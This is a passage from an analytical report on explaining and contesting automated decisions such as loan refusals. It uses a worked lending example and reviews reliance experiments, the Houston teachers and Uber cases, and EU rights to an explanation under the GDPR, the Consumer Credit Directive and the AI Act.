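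Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that when people make the final decision, a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how good that decision will be. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they kept their first answer in 72% of the cases where the system disagreed. Professional recruiters in another experiment made the opposite mistake of relying too much on the system. Those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

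Explanations should help users tell good advice from bad, but the evidence that they do is mostly disappointing. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction. The researchers also built biased models, including one that found pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With highlights, which pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

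Language models may make the problem worse because their explanations are fluent. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

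Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference. These experiments used older models, but newer ones won't necessarily solve the problem, because users may check less carefully when a system is seldom wrong, as the recruiters' results suggest.

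Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. By the same logic, "the record shows a late payment in March" is more useful to a loan officer than a SHAP value of −30, because the officer can look up the payment.

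Buijsman recommends avoiding systems that in effect make the decision and leave a person to check it. Instead, AI should support people so that they can explain the final decision without referring to an opaque output. At Ana's lender, a program could gather her bank records and flag a late payment that looks like a mistake, while the officer decides by published criteria. The lender would lose any extra accuracy that an opaque scoring model offers, and London would object to that loss in medicine. But the experiments show that users often fail to turn a model's accuracy into better decisions.

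### Testing whether the options are real

An explanation passes the autonomy test if the person can name her real options and those options work when she tries them. A tester can check this in four steps.

1. **Ask what she could do now.** The tester gives Ana the explanation when she would normally receive it and asks for her options, including going to another lender or doing nothing.
2. **Ask which of these she could manage, and by when.** An option that requires her to double her income within a year may exist only on paper.
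3. **Try them.** The tester runs the altered records through the live system. With only a list of the factors that counted against her, Ana might suggest moving out of district D, which gives 530 and another refusal. With the table of routes, she might suggest the new job and the extra savings, which give 560.
4. **Follow people who acted.** If 100 refused applicants follow the lender's advice and only 60 of them get a loan, the lender should find out what went wrong for the other 40. It may have raised its threshold in the meantime, so its letters should state how long the advice will hold.

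The lender's explanation can pass this test even if Ana has no way to qualify. If she correctly concludes that she won't get this loan within two years, she can look elsewhere. The explanation fails if she spends those two years on changes that were never going to qualify her.

The tester can't try out the treatments with patients, but can ask patients to describe their choices in their own words and compare what they expect with the medical evidence. For doctors and loan officers, the tester can mix wrong recommendations into practice cases and count how many the users reject with and without explanations. The tester must also count the correct recommendations they reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

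## Making a decision open to challenge

Every route in Ana's table of options assumes that the lender was right to refuse her. Suppose it was wrong. A credit agency has mixed up her record with that of another woman with a similar name, and the late payment is the other woman's. The deduction for district D may also be unlawful. Górski points out that EU consumer credit law requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about an applicant's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The lender might struggle to show that an address is one of these circumstances. Removing only the late payment would bring Ana to 540 points, and removing only the deduction would bring her to 530, both still below the threshold. Removing both would bring her to 570 and get her the loan.

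Now suppose the lender tells Ana that she would have got the loan with €12,000 more in savings. This is true, but she can't learn from it that the lender counts her address or has someone else's late payment on her file. She may spend years saving to make up for that error.

Such advice is a form of recourse, which takes the decision as given, whereas contestability is for decisions that may be wrong. To contest the refusal, Ana needs grounds, meaning a reason it is wrong by a standard the lender must respect. She also needs a procedure in which somebody must hear her and can change the result. The table of her points would give her one ground, because she knows she has never paid late. It wouldn't show whether the lender is allowed to count her address or whom she can complain to.

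### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Henin and Le Métayer (2022), in *Beyond explainability*, distinguish explanations from justifications. An explanation describes how a system reached its result and depends only on the system. A justification is an argument that the result is good, so it needs a standard from outside the system, such as a law or policy. Someone who contests a decision argues that it is bad by such a standard.

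"Your address took 30 points off your score" explains the deduction. To justify it, the lender would have to say something like "Borrowers in district D default more often than others with the same income, savings and payment record, and the law allows us to take this into account." Ana could dispute both the claim about defaults and the claim about the law. The first is doubtful if the training data included only a handful of borrowers from the district.

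Górski makes a similar distinction with terms from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification is the case they can make for it. A court's judgment, for example, should set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. A judge may not just write that an expert witness has decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank likewise should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score. He concludes that formulas and numerical weights are of no use to consumers, and that lenders owe them a justification instead.

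That goes too far in Ana's case. A lender that had to give only a justification could write that it "takes regional risk into account as permitted by law". She would not learn that this lowered her score by 30 points, or that the refusal depended on it once the late payment was gone. The comparison with judges is also weak, because few rejected borrowers have anything like an appeal to a higher court, which is part of why we can tolerate some gap between a judge's real motives and written reasons. Ana needs the causal explanation to identify what to challenge. She also needs the justification to find out whether her challenge will succeed.

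### What people can challenge, and when

Writers on contestability agree that Ana should be able to dispute her refusal. They disagree about how much else should be open to challenge.

Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) argues for "contestability by design". As quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), he says developers should at least build a system so that users and third parties can effectively get a person to intervene in a given decision. He also wants a representative group of stakeholders to help design the system, so that they can catch problems before it makes any decisions. A resident of district D in such a group might well have asked about the 30 points.

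Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied how organisations and individuals responded to an ethics framework in which Australia's government proposed contestability as a separate principle. Of the 116 published responses, 65 discussed contestability or related ideas such as appeal and redress. The draft let people challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Microsoft thought this too narrow and wanted to include the whole AI system. Others wanted to add the training data, the decision rules and effects on groups. Some wanted lawyers or public bodies to be able to act for people who lacked the means, and Victoria's information commissioner suggested that people whom an algorithm might affect in future should also have standing.

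Most respondents pictured the same review process that already exists for human decisions, with an internal complaint first and then an ombudsman, regulator or court. Adobe warned that internal reviews could burden small firms. National Australia Bank worried that a person who remade a decision might introduce bias. The sample came mostly from universities and companies, and Lyons and colleagues note that it leaves out many of the people these systems affect most.

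Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals in the United States should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to audits and other system-wide controls. They classify existing procedures by whether the law sets precise rules or open standards, and by whether it only prescribes a procedure or also gives the challenger substantive rights. The GDPR's right to contest certain automated decisions is an open standard that is mostly about procedure. The US Fair Credit Billing Act is nearly the opposite, with precise rules and substantive rights. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must then acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, and it may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

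A precise rule of this kind would suit Ana's late payment, because the payment is either hers or not. It would suit the district deduction less well, because someone has to judge whether an address is relevant enough to count, and a lender with 30 days to decide would probably just say it is.

*Contestable AI by Design*, a framework by Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, has the widest scope. Developers build in safeguards, and the staff who run the system can correct or override it. People subject to its decisions get explanations, interactive controls, tools for scrutiny and a way to request human intervention. Third parties can use some of the same tools on behalf of individuals and groups. This work starts while an organisation is still deciding what to use the system for.

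| | Open to challenge | Who may challenge | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almada | a decision, and the design | users, third parties, stakeholder panels | during design and after a decision |
| Responses in Lyons and colleagues | output and use, for many also data and design | the person affected, representatives, groups | mostly after a decision |
| Kaminski and Urban | significant AI decisions | the person affected | after a decision |
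| Alfrink and colleagues | decisions and development | decision subjects, staff, third parties | throughout |

The choice among these hardly matters for the late payment, but it matters a great deal for the district deduction. If people had only an individual right that applies after a decision, Ana might get her refusal overturned while the lender went on deducting 30 points from her neighbours, most of whom would never know.

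### What experts on regulation make of the link

Legal texts often assume that explanations will help people challenge decisions, without saying how. For the 2025 paper *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design. Each expert sorted 40 cards, which named mechanisms for explaining or contesting decisions, into groups of their own choosing. They then discussed a French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm from the points of view of the agency and a fictional claimant the algorithm had flagged.

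The experts often put the explanation cards into a single group. They spread the contestation cards across groups such as control, appeals, rectification, court remedies and auditing. Some knew a lot about appeals and redress but had never heard of "contestability" as a research field. If a clause requires a system to be "contestable", one reader could therefore respond with an audit and another with a complaints desk.

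Schmude and colleagues draw three distinctions from the interviews. Descriptive explanations cover how a system works, while normative ones cover why anyone is entitled to use it this way. People can contest decisions individually or together, and they can do so in court or through other channels, such as mediation or an ombudsperson. The experts thought descriptive explanations were a poor basis for contesting a decision, since knowing how it was made doesn't show that it was legitimate. They expected collective action to work better than individual complaints against a bad pattern of decisions.

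They also saw cases where neither explanations nor appeals would help much, for example when a system is meant to punish people or singles out vulnerable groups for checks. A claimant who successfully disputes one fraud flag may get another the next year.

The researchers recruited all 14 experts from European universities and public institutions, partly through their own networks, so we can't tell from the interviews how common these views are.

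### Notice and reasons: the Houston teachers

*Beyond Explanation* lists five points at which a challenge like Ana's can fail. The person may get no reasons, get reasons but no evidence, have evidence but nowhere to take it, reach a forum that has no standards to apply, or win without anything changing as a result.

The applicant first has to know that there is something to challenge. The letter should tell her that the lender has refused the loan, that a program produced the score, and where and by when she can object. Myers West surveyed 519 people whose posts or accounts had been removed from social media. *Designing for Contestation* reports that 245 of them did not appeal. Some did not know how, and others expected no answer.

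To challenge a decision, a person also needs reasons detailed enough to expose a mistake. Houston's school district did not give its teachers such reasons. It rated them with a program from the software company SAS and used the scores in decisions about dismissal. The program compared students' test results with its predictions and attributed the difference to the teacher. Teachers got their scores and a general description of the method, but SAS kept the formulas and code secret, even from the district. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce the scores.

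In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge applied an older rule that public employers who want to dismiss a teacher must give the cause in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it. The judge found that a teacher given only a score had no meaningful way to do that, and allowed the due process claim to go to trial. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over unverifiable scores.

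The district had also admitted that it would not promptly fix a score it knew to be wrong. Every teacher's score depended on everyone else's, so correcting one meant paying SAS to run the whole analysis again, which could change every other teacher's score. Even perfect reasons for a score would have been of limited use to a teacher who couldn't get an error fixed promptly. Ana's lender can correct her record more easily because doing so doesn't change any other applicant's score.

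The judge did not order SAS to publish anything. On this reasoning, an employer can keep a supplier's trade secret, but then it can't use it to dismiss people. That seems a sensible way to divide the burden, because it was the employer who chose the supplier, not the teacher.

### Evidence

Ana says the late payment isn't hers, but the lender says its file shows one. To pursue the dispute, she needs the entry itself, with the creditor's name, the account number and the date. She can then ask the creditor whether the account was ever hers.

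To challenge the district deduction, she needs to show that it exists. *Beyond Explanation* proposes a right to test decisions, which would let her do this without access to the model. She would enter her own record with an address across the district boundary and see the score rise. An applicant to the tutoring company iTutorGroup ran a similar test without such a right. After being rejected, she applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took up the matter and obtained a $365,000 settlement in 2023.

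Once Ana has shown that the deduction exists, it makes sense for the lender to have to justify it rather than for her to prove it unjustified, since only the lender has the repayment records. She should also be able to bring up facts that the formula has no feature for, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Landau, Dempsey, Kamar and Bellovin recommend this for government systems. According to Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, they argue that if the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", nobody should presume that the factors in the program are the only way to show it.

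In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart examined how much evidence matters in practice by collecting 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions and comparing those where the challengers got evidence about the system with those where they did not.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers won 93% of the decided cases when they had some access and 9% when they had none. All six defeats in the first row were cases against online platforms, which Section 230, a US law, shields from much liability regardless of the evidence.

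The gap between 93% and 9% probably overstates the value of evidence. Only 11 of the cases without access had reached a decision, and one person coded all of the cases. Stewart also warns that lawyers take strong cases to court. In borderline cases, challengers counted as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if they had only a general complaint. People with a specific claim have a better case to begin with, so some of the association follows from how Stewart defined access.

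### A reviewer who can change the result: Uber

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority's findings, summarised in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, cover events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and it blocked accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

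The authority found that Uber had made these decisions fully automatically and had not told drivers enough about them. CNIL, the French regulator, also worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the process. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human," according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

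Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board, but it has appealed, and no court has ruled on the fine. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews. A policy is weak evidence of human review. Logs would be better evidence if they recorded who opened a driver's file, how long they spent on it and how often they disagreed with the system.

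The drivers won with help from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, which complained on behalf of 171 of them in 2020. A driver who lost an account that year waited six years for the finding, and a fine does not by itself repay anyone's lost income.

Having a person in the process is not enough either. European regulators require human involvement that is "not a token review" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). At Ana's lender, a token review might be an employee adding up the points again, getting 500 and confirming the refusal, even though nobody disputed the arithmetic. A useful reviewer has to be able to check the facts behind the record, correct it and set the district deduction aside.

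A review can also fail in a less obvious way if the reviewer considers Ana's two objections one at a time. Without the late payment she scores 540, and without the district deduction she scores 530. Both scores still lead to a refusal, so the reviewer rejects each objection because it makes no difference. Each step is correct, but Ana loses a case she should have won, because the two corrections together raise her score to 570. Reviewers therefore need to make all the justified corrections before comparing the score with the threshold.

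### Correcting similar cases

If Ana wins, the lender should approve her loan. It should also tell the credit agency about the mistake, or the next lender will find the same late payment. The agency should then check the other woman's file, which may be missing a late payment.

The district deduction affects more people. If it is unlawful, the lender has to remove it for everyone and look at past refusals, but it doesn't need to reopen them all. Removing the deduction adds 30 points, so it changes the result for exactly those refused applicants from the district who scored between 530 and 559. The lender can find them with one search of its records. It should fix known errors in people's files first, because otherwise the search would miss people like Ana, whose score rises from 500 to 540 when her file is corrected.

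None of these applicants has complained, and many may not know they have reason to. Several respondents in Lyons and colleagues' study said that victims of a bad system should not have to do all the work of correcting it, and that discrimination is hard to see from a single case.

### Explanations that reduce appeals

A study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found that better explanations made people less inclined to challenge a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another read how the AI worked, and a third read how it had reached its recommendation. All rated their intention to appeal on a seven-point scale.

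| Explanation | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| None | 5.26 |
| How the AI works | 4.46 |
| How it reached this recommendation | 4.33 |

Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, also on a seven-point scale.

One reading is that the explanations helped people understand the decisions. Someone who sees how a decision was made may accept that it is right and not appeal. One of the experts in *Two Means to an End Goal* hoped explanations would have this effect, so that people would not appeal only to delay a decision they don't really dispute. It's also possible that people without an explanation wanted to appeal mainly to find out what had happened.

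The other reading is that the explanations pacified people, and two results support it. First, a general explanation of how an AI system works lowered the intention to appeal nearly as much as an explanation of the recommendation, even though it contains almost no information about whether a particular ruling is correct. Second, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a court can produce that feeling with a courteous text whether or not the ruling is sound.

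An older experiment suggests the same thing. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) split 30 people into three groups and gave them advice from a nutrition app with a real explanation, an explanation that contained no information, or no explanation. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, but the groups were small, so this result is only suggestive.

The Dublin figures don't separate appeals against wrong rulings from appeals against correct ones, so they can't settle the matter. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 people and rightly refuses 900, and tries three kinds of refusal letter.

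| Letter | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Soothing explanation | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Informative explanation | 70 | 180 | 250 |

The last two letters reduce appeals by the same amount, but the soothing letter leaves 75 wrong refusals unchallenged, compared with only 30 for the informative one. To test whether a letter helps people understand a decision or just pacifies them, an experiment would have to include decisions with known mistakes and count how many people notice. People may also act differently from how they say they would in an imagined case, particularly once an appeal takes time and money.

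People seem to value the chance to object to a decision separately from an explanation of it. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) described loan decisions to 267 people and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the result. People rated the information they received as fairer when there was an explanation, and the procedure as fairer when the applicant could contest the result. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. These ratings also measure perceptions, so a lender could raise them by adding an appeals form even if nobody reviewed the appeals.

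### Testing whether challenges work

Decisions are contestable in practice if wrong ones get found and reversed without taking more time, money or effort than the challenger can manage. The share of appeals that succeed, which organisations often report, can be a very misleading measure of this. Suppose Ana's lender wrongly refuses 100 people. Of these, 60 notice the mistake, 20 appeal and 16 win. The lender can report that 80% of justified appeals succeed, although 84 of the 100 wrong refusals still stand.

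Something like this may be happening in American health insurance, where many of the decisions don't involve AI. In 2023, according to the research organisation KFF, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of private Medicare plans' denials of treatment requests. The plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those, which is less than a tenth of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so we can't assume that the rest would have been reversed at the same rate.

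A tester can find out about the decisions nobody challenges in two ways. One is to have an independent reviewer go through a random sample of the files from the beginning. The other is to give volunteers invented applications with refusal letters, some of which contain a known error, and let them use the normal appeals process. The errors should include a wrong entry in the record, an unlawful rule, and a combination like Ana's, where correcting either error alone is not enough. Some volunteers should get correct refusals, to expose a reviewer who reverses everything.

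The tester should record the stage at which each attempt to correct a wrong refusal failed. If volunteers don't notice the error, the letter needs better reasons. If they notice it but don't appeal, the procedure may be hard to find or look pointless. If they appeal with good evidence and lose, the problem is the reviewer. The tester should also check whether the lender corrected the same error for people who had not appealed.

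To measure the burden of challenging a decision, the lender needs to ask people who have tried, including those who gave up. It should ask how many hours and letters the challenge took, what they paid for advice, how long they waited and what they lost in the meantime. If Ana gets her loan after four months and somebody else has bought the flat, the lender will record a successful appeal even though she lost the flat.

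## Answering a legal request for an explanation

Ana doesn't have to cite a law when she asks her lender why it refused her loan. The lender must work out which laws apply, because they differ on who must answer and what the answer must cover. It must then write a reply and decide whether it may keep anything secret. EU law now contains three rights to an explanation that could cover her case.

### Which right applies

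The oldest is Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which is part of the general right of access. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and about those decisions' significance and expected consequences. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. Ana's refusal meets all three conditions if no loan officer took part.

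A decision still falls within the GDPR's scope if an employee merely clicks "confirm". In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had to explain why it had deactivated several drivers, because the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic role.

The company that made the decision may be different from the one that sent the refusal. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if a lender or other third party relies heavily on that score. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how, before this ruling, a bank could refer people with a bad score to SCHUFA, which would reply that the bank had made the decision. Ana's lender calculates its own score, so it has to answer her itself.

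The score must also have had an actual effect. In April 2021, a consumer in Austria asked a credit agency for an explanation, two years after a mail-order company had looked up the consumer's score. A lower court thought it was enough that a bad score could lead the company to refuse payment by invoice or instalments. The agency appealed, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), sided with it in June because nobody had established that the company had refused this consumer anything.

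Germany's Federal Court of Justice also requires an actual effect but makes it easier to prove. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) analyses the four cases against SCHUFA that the court decided on 21 October 2026. Claimants must show that SCHUFA sent their score to a company and that the company, or one of its affiliates, decided against them at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six higher regional courts had required more proof, although customers can hardly know how a bank weighs a score internally.

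The second right, in Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can demand human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It also lets the consumer express a view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. The right applies even if the processing is not the sole basis of the decision, such as when a loan officer decides.

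The directive mostly covers loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. It binds governments, so Ana would have to rely on the national law that implements it. If her country is late in passing that law, she generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

The third right, in Article 86 of the AI Act, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only if the system is one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision has a significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

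It is unclear whether Article 86 has any practical force yet. The 2026 amending regulation postponed the Chapter III duties for Annex III systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

Two other provisions weaken that reading. Article 6(2), which classifies Annex III systems as "high-risk", is in Chapter III, and the European Commission's proposal for the amendment postponed it along with the duties. A deployer could argue that until Article 6(2) applies, there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were in use before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly.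 The original cut-off was 2 August 2026, and the Commission proposed postponing that too.

Article 86 is probably best read as being in force but binding few deployers, if any, before December 2027. The delay matters little for loans, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It matters more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected partly because of an AI score. The Consumer Credit Directive doesn't cover her, and the GDPR right may not apply, because a person made the decision.

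| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | whoever made the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | the lender | the deployer |
| If a person made the final decision | usually no right, unless the person relied heavily on a score | still applies | still applies |
| Must the system be AI? | no | no | yes |
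| In force | since May 2018 | since 20 November 2026 | disputed until December 2027 |

The third row could matter for Ana. If a credit officer picked the lender's weights from experience, the formula probably isn't an AI system under the Act, but the first two rights still apply.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. One would reword Article 22, which restricts automated decisions. Another would let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data, which could affect someone who asks for an explanation in order to sue over a loan. Lenders have to follow the present text unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt these amendments.

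### What the EU court requires

The leading ruling on what an explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or a sufficient reason why it couldn't. The court that had to enforce this judgment didn't know exactly what it required, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union.

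Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears in this context only in the preamble. The EU court found such a right in Article 15(1)(h). The court's main statements correspond to the five meanings as follows.

| What the court said | Meaning | What follows for Ana's lender |
|---|---|---|
| The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" | causal | It describes the formula that refused her, not lending in general |
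| The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible | causal | Ana can follow it without training |
| She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how | data-use and causal | It names all four items and the effect of each |
| Complexity is no excuse | causal | A lender with a neural network owes an explanation too |
| Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough | against code-access | Sending Ana the program doesn't answer her |
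| It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result | causal | It can give her the scores for altered records |
| The explanation should enable her to state her view and contest the decision | contestability | She can spot an error in it |

The first statement comes from paragraph 66 of the ruling, as quoted by datenschutz-notizen. The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement that the explanation be faithful. A language model's untested reasons would not meet that requirement.

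The third statement contains two duties. Thomas Helbing summarises it as letting the person understand which data the company used "and in what manner". A list of the four items would meet only the first duty.

The fifth statement shouldn't stop the lender from showing Ana her points. The court objected to complex formulas because they don't help people understand, but Ana can check a sum of five numbers herself. Sending her 40 pages of credit policy would fail, even if her points were included.

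The ruling does little to support the autonomy meaning of explainability. The right arises from a decision, so someone who only wants to know how to prepare for a loan application can't use it, although Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to include some general information about the logic in its privacy notice. Hubrig objects that the German judgments turn a right meant for self-determination into a means of limiting damage afterwards. This describes the result fairly, but the judges could reply that Article 22 itself covers only decisions with a significant effect.

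### One court's recipe

The sixth statement is the most practical, and a German court has required it. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to many banks for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them had refused. The court ordered the credit agency to list the data behind each score and to state, for every item, what the score would have been without it. The court thought this would help her avoid behaviour that lowered her score, and that she could do nothing with the mathematical derivation.

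If Ana's lender followed the same method, it would tell her that she would have scored 540 without the late payment and 530 without the address. The result for her income depends on the comparison, as it does with SHAP values. She would have scored 440 with no income but 520 with the average applicant's income of 40. A lender that uses this method therefore has to say what value it substituted for the item it removed.

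Removing items one at a time can hide their effect. Suppose a formula deducts 40 points for one or more late payments, and an applicant has two. Removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to affect the score. The Bayreuth court therefore required the agency to remove similar items together when none of them makes a difference by itself.

This rule doesn't help when the items are of different kinds. Model B deducts 60 points only when an applicant has both a late payment and a district D address. Removing either one would raise Ana's score by 60 points, so she might expect 620 without both, but she would get 560. The lender should therefore also tell her what her score would be without both.

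A credit agency is also limited in what it can explain, because it may not know the bank's threshold. Someone refused credit on the basis of an agency's score may need two explanations, one from the agency about the score and one from the bank about how it used the score.

The woman in Bayreuth also received €3,000 in damages. The court accepted that she might well have been refused anyway, but compensated her for feeling powerless because she didn't know which of her data counted against her or how to act. Most of her other demands failed, and she had to pay three quarters of the costs of the case.

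### When the logic is a trade secret

In *Dun & Bradstreet* the EU court also ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by saying it would reveal a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at risk, as an Austrian provision had done.

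The four German judgments show how this works against SCHUFA, which holds data on about 68 million people, according to vzbv. SCHUFA had withheld its weights since 2014, when the Federal Court treated them as a trade secret.

The claimant in the leading case, I ZR 227/25, had received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023. A table listed the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies in the past year, along with ratings from "++" downwards for types of data such as past payment problems and length of credit history. SCHUFA had given the same bank estimates of his probability of paying that ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter didn't explain why they varied. A regional court dismissed this part of his claim. The higher court in Dresden then ordered SCHUFA to tell him, among other things, how it weighted the most influential criteria.

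SCHUFA won its appeals in all four cases. The Federal Court set aside the orders against it and sent the cases back to Dresden, because the lower court had not checked whether the scores had affected anybody. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the written reasons, 30 to 33 pages for each case, contain a good deal that is unfavourable to SCHUFA.

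If a score did decide whether someone got a contract, the 2023 letter was not enough. SCHUFA would have to explain the criteria behind each rating and how it weighed the types of data against each other. It would also have to explain obvious oddities, such as why one bank received such different figures. The court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that these explanations would reveal a protected algorithm. Even a genuine trade secret is not absolutely protected, so a court or authority would have to balance the interests.

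The claimants didn't get everything they wanted either, because the GDPR gives them no right to an explanation of a score's "Aussagekraft", roughly how informative it is. SCHUFA also says it calculates its "base score" only to inform consumers and doesn't send it to companies. If the Dresden court confirms this, SCHUFA may not have to explain the score that consumers see.

The judges also found two phrases in the Dresden order too vague: "Aussagekraft" and the criteria that influence the score "most strongly". Slides by Blasek (2025) on the planned German scoring law include both phrases among the duties. Wording that seems precise enough for a statute can still be too vague for a bailiff to tell whether a company has complied.

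Ana's lender would find it unusually hard to keep its formula secret, because the formula is so short. If the lender tells her that an income of 30 added 60 points and savings of 2 added 10, she can work out that the weights are 2 and 5. With the starting value and the two deductions, she has the whole formula. The Bayreuth court thought that nobody could rebuild an agency's system from the scores a person would get with each item left out, which is plausible for a system with hundreds of criteria but false for this one.

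The lender still can't refuse outright. It should first give Ana everything it considers harmless to disclose, such as the data it used and how changing them affects the result. It should then identify what it wants to withhold, explain what harm disclosure would do, and offer the withheld information to the authority or court. Saying only that its weights are confidential would not be enough. A claim that applicants could hide debts if they knew a certain threshold would be more specific, but nothing in this formula seems to allow that. The lender may also find it awkward to insist on secrecy now that SCHUFA publishes the points in its new score.

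### How the right works in practice

Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, examined cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They group the disputes into those about the scope of the right, the content of the explanation, and the balance between the right and other interests. They expect the AI Act's right to an explanation to raise similar questions because it also leaves much unspecified.

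Of the later cases, the Austrian mail-order case was about scope, *Dun & Bradstreet* was mainly about content and balance, and the SCHUFA cases involve all three. These cases also show how slowly the right can work. The Austrian consumer's request had still not succeeded in June 2026, after more than five years. The claimants in the SCHUFA cases must return to Dresden to argue about letters from 2023.

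A company's explanation software may not produce what the law requires, even if the company wants to comply. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation for a bank's automated credit decision. These included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which point to a similar applicant who got a different result. Nine experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals.

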